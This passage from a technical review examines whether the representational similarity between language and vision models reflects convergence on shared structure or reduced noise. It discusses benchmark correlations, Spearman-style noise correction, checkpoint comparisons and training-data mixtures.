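GSM8K scores did not correlate significantly with alignment on DOCCI and had no consistent relation to it on the other datasets. Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlations for MMLU and ARC.

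The positive correlation on DOCCI is good evidence that the relation between capability and alignment also holds outside the Wikipedia captions. The differences between datasets are less certain. With 21 models, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.32 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.66, and roughly 0.04 to 0.74 for a correlation of 0.46. These intervals treat the models as independent, but many belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The explanation about caption quality also fits CC3M poorly, because its captions in this experiment were short descriptions written by a model, which are not obviously noisier than the DOCCI summaries.

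The reply also addresses a different question from the one Koepke and colleagues asked. A correlation across all 21 models includes weak early ones such as BLOOMZ. If alignment rose from the early models to those of 2024 and then stayed level, the overall correlation could still be 0.66. The correlation of 0.46 on WIT-1024 is also compatible with a negative $R^2$ on the same data. Fitting a line to the older models' DOCCI scores and checking how well it predicts the newer models' scores would test the disagreement directly.

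Herbst and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation between alignment and GSM8K scores to what the benchmark tests. MMLU and ARC test factual knowledge about the world, some of which vision models may also represent, while GSM8K mostly tests mathematical reasoning. They conclude that alignment is not a universal proxy for capability.

This pattern counts against the simplest version of the quality explanation, in which alignment reflects one general quality that also raises every benchmark score, including GSM8K. The evidence is limited, because a significant correlation with MMLU and a nonsignificant one with GSM8K need not differ significantly. GSM8K also requires a correct chain of steps and an exact final answer, so a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to how it represents a caption.

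A narrower version of the quality explanation remains plausible. Better models may encode the meaning of captions with less noise, and models that do so may also score higher on tests of knowledge. Convergence on a representation of visible objects and scenes would produce the same pattern. The missing correlation with GSM8K is more of a problem for the broader 2024 argument, which relied partly on GSM8K as evidence that alignment accompanies better performance in general.

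### When better performance does not bring alignment

Alignment and model quality also do not always rise together in experiments that vary how much information two modalities share. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) created artificial data in which each input has some features common to both modalities and some found in only one. Networks had to predict a label that depended on a fixed number of features. The researchers controlled how much of the useful information was shared by choosing how many of those features were common to both modalities. They trained a separate network on each modality, varied the depth of one from one to ten layers, and measured alignment with CKA.

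When the label depended only on shared features, alignment and performance were strongly correlated. As more of the label came from features unique to one modality, the typical correlation fell toward zero, and in some runs it became negative. Deeper networks performed better in all of these settings, but alignment reliably rose with performance only when the modalities shared most of what the task required. This is likely because a better network uses more of its representation for whatever its task requires, including features that the other modality lacks.

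The same held for real data. On a dataset that pairs images of digits with recordings of spoken digits, where both modalities carry the same information, alignment correlated with the two networks' performance at 0.94 and 0.97. The correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 on four datasets for recognizing emotion, sentiment, humor or sarcasm in videos, tasks to which tone of voice, facial expression and words each contribute something different.

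Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also repeated the 2024 comparison on damaged Wikipedia image-caption pairs. They deleted a share of the characters in each caption and replaced the same share of the pixels in each image with random values. With 5 percent damage, alignment still rose with text prediction performance. At 25 percent, the correlation had vanished, and some less aligned models predicted text better than more aligned ones.

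This experiment is weaker evidence about unique information than the artificial data are. Deleting characters from a caption removes information it shared with the image but adds none that is unique to the caption. It also produces misspelled text unlike most of what language models are trained on. Small BLOOM models became the best predictors when more characters were deleted, which suggests that the ranking partly reflected how well each model handles misspellings.

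The artificial data are the most relevant part for the 2024 result. On these data, networks improved without becoming more aligned, which rules out a general law that better models become more aligned. But captions and images share a lot of information, and then both explanations predict a positive correlation.

All of these correlations are observational, as is most earlier work on alignment and performance, according to *To Align or Not to Align* (2025). That study adds a contrastive objective of adjustable strength and measures how the forced alignment affects each modality's performance. Such an intervention can show whether more alignment makes a model better. Testing whether better models become more aligned by themselves would instead require varying quality while holding other things constant.

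### Using same-modality agreement to correct for noise

If noise is the explanation, a less noisy language model should agree more with other language models as well as with vision models. This makes same-modality agreement a useful covariate, meaning a variable to adjust for. Suppose that all language models encode the same underlying structure with reliability $r_A$, and all vision models do so with reliability $r_B$. By Spearman's formula, two language models then agree at $r_A$ and two vision models at $r_B$, so

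$$\frac{s_{\text{vision-language}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{language-language}} \times s_{\text{vision-vision}}}} = s_{\text{true}}.$$

In the invented example, less noise raises the vision-language score from 0.20 to 0.27, but the ratio stays at 0.30. Convergence raises the score by the same amount and also raises the ratio, from 0.30 to 0.40. A study could check whether this ratio rises across groups of increasingly capable language models.

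Published ceilings suggest that language models' representations contain little noise when the models all represent the same clean text. The RSA between language models on Gemini's descriptions is at least 0.92. If that were their reliability, noise on the language side would lower the vision-language score by at most about 4 percent, because $\sqrt{0.92}$ is 0.96. The RSA of 0.75 on the original Wikipedia captions would allow a reduction of about 13 percent.

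These figures probably understate the noise in comparisons between language and vision models. Two language models given the same caption can respond to its wording in the same way, which raises their agreement with each other but not with a vision model. A better estimate of reliability would use different captions of the same image.

Balestriero and LeCun made such an estimate for three small text encoders trained on captions from Flickr30k, which has five human captions per photograph. The encoders had the same size and training captions but different objectives. One learned to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, another to match altered copies of a single caption, and the third to predict the next token. For 32 directions of each encoder's vectors, they compared the variation between photographs with the variation among captions of the same photograph. They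 summarized the result as a scene-explained fraction, which is the square root of each direction's reliability, averaged over the directions, so it corresponds to $\sqrt{r_A}$ in Spearman's formula.

They also reported the squared distance between each encoder's vectors and those of DINOv2 after the best rotation. With 32 standardized directions, unrelated vectors have an expected squared distance of 64 before any rotation, so dividing the reported distance by 64 and subtracting the result from one gives an average correlation. Dividing this correlation by the scene-explained fraction corrects it for noise on the text side.

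| What the encoder learned to do | Scene-explained fraction | Squared distance | Average correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 0.804 | 33.5 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Match altered copies of one caption | 0.655 | 39.4 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Predict the next token | 0.608 | 40.3 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The uncorrected correlations differ by about a quarter, but the corrected ones are almost equal. This pattern would arise if the encoders overlapped equally with DINOv2 but had different amounts of noise. The encoder with the highest alignment seems to lead because it is less sensitive to caption wording, not because it shares more with DINOv2 once the effects of wording are removed.

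The correction is rough, because it applies one average to 32 directions and ignores the small correlation that fitting a rotation creates by chance. Three small encoders with different objectives are also a poor substitute for a series of increasingly good language models. But the result shows that noise can account for sizable differences in alignment, and the same calculation would work for large language models on any dataset with several captions per image.

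### Checkpoints, matched data and joint scaling

Comparing checkpoints, the saved states of one model during its training, removes differences in architecture and training data. In the Flickr experiments, Balestriero and LeCun trained a vision encoder separately from the text encoders and compared them at matching stages. Alignment started at chance and rose during training for every objective, which confirms that learning itself raises alignment. This result can't separate the explanations, because a network early in training has learned little structure and also encodes it noisily. Tracking the corrected correlation across checkpoints would show whether the structure or the noise changes.

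Alignment may not always follow text prediction, even within a single training run. The next-token encoder predicted held-out captions best well before training ended. From then until the end of training, its predictions got worse, but its mutual kNN alignment with DINOv2 barely changed, going from 0.124 to 0.122.

Balestriero and LeCun ran a stronger test by training three encoders of 109 million parameters on the same texts from 940 million web images, with the same number of training samples. On WIT-1024, the encoder trained to match different texts about one image had an alignment score of 0.184, compared with 0.111 for the one trained on next-token prediction and 0.088 for the one trained to match altered copies of one text. Model size and the amount of data can't explain these differences. General language ability can't either, since the best-aligned encoder does not generate text but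 scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The average of 0.184 leaves out a run with a different training setting that reached only 0.121, and including it lowers the average to 0.168. Also, a captioning model that processes images with CLIP wrote most of the texts, so visual information may have influenced what they describe. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that alignment depends on what a model learns to treat as similar, not only on how capable it is. It doesn't favor convergence over noise reduction, because the scene-explained fraction was again highest for the best-aligned objective.

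More data did not always raise alignment either. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers increased the number of source images for the texts from 0.4 million to 51 million. Alignment stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 when the encoder matched altered copies of one text, but it rose from 0.090 to 0.115 when the encoder matched different texts about one image.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, varied the training text of ordinary language models. Every model had 3 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens, but the share of text involving reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They measured alignment as mutual kNN on Wikipedia pairs with $k = 20$, averaged over three vision models. Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text up to 75 percent and fell at 100 percent.

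They suggest that code and mathematics are structured like visual scenes, but that a model trained only on them lacks the vocabulary to connect this structure to visual concepts. The experiment does not test this hypothesis in isolation. When the team connected the same language models to a vision encoder and trained them to answer questions about images, performance also improved as the share of code and mathematics rose to about 75 percent. Alignment therefore varied while model size and data volume stayed constant, but it was still associated with one kind of model quality. The team appears to have trained one model per mixture, so the size of random differences between runs is unknown.

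The remaining test is to improve the vision and language models together. The comparison by You and colleagues covers several sizes of both, but its 12 language models come from the older BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. It therefore can't show whether the plateau among newer language models would disappear with better vision models.

Pairing each of several newer language models with each of several newer vision models could also test the noise explanation. If the overlap is fixed, the score is a constant multiplied by one factor for the language model and another for the vision model. Suppose a weak pair scores 0.10, and replacing either model with a better one gives 0.13. Replacing both should then give about 0.17, since each replacement multiplies the score by 1.3. A score well above 0.17 would suggest that the two better models have more in common than the weaker ones did, which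 is what convergence requires.
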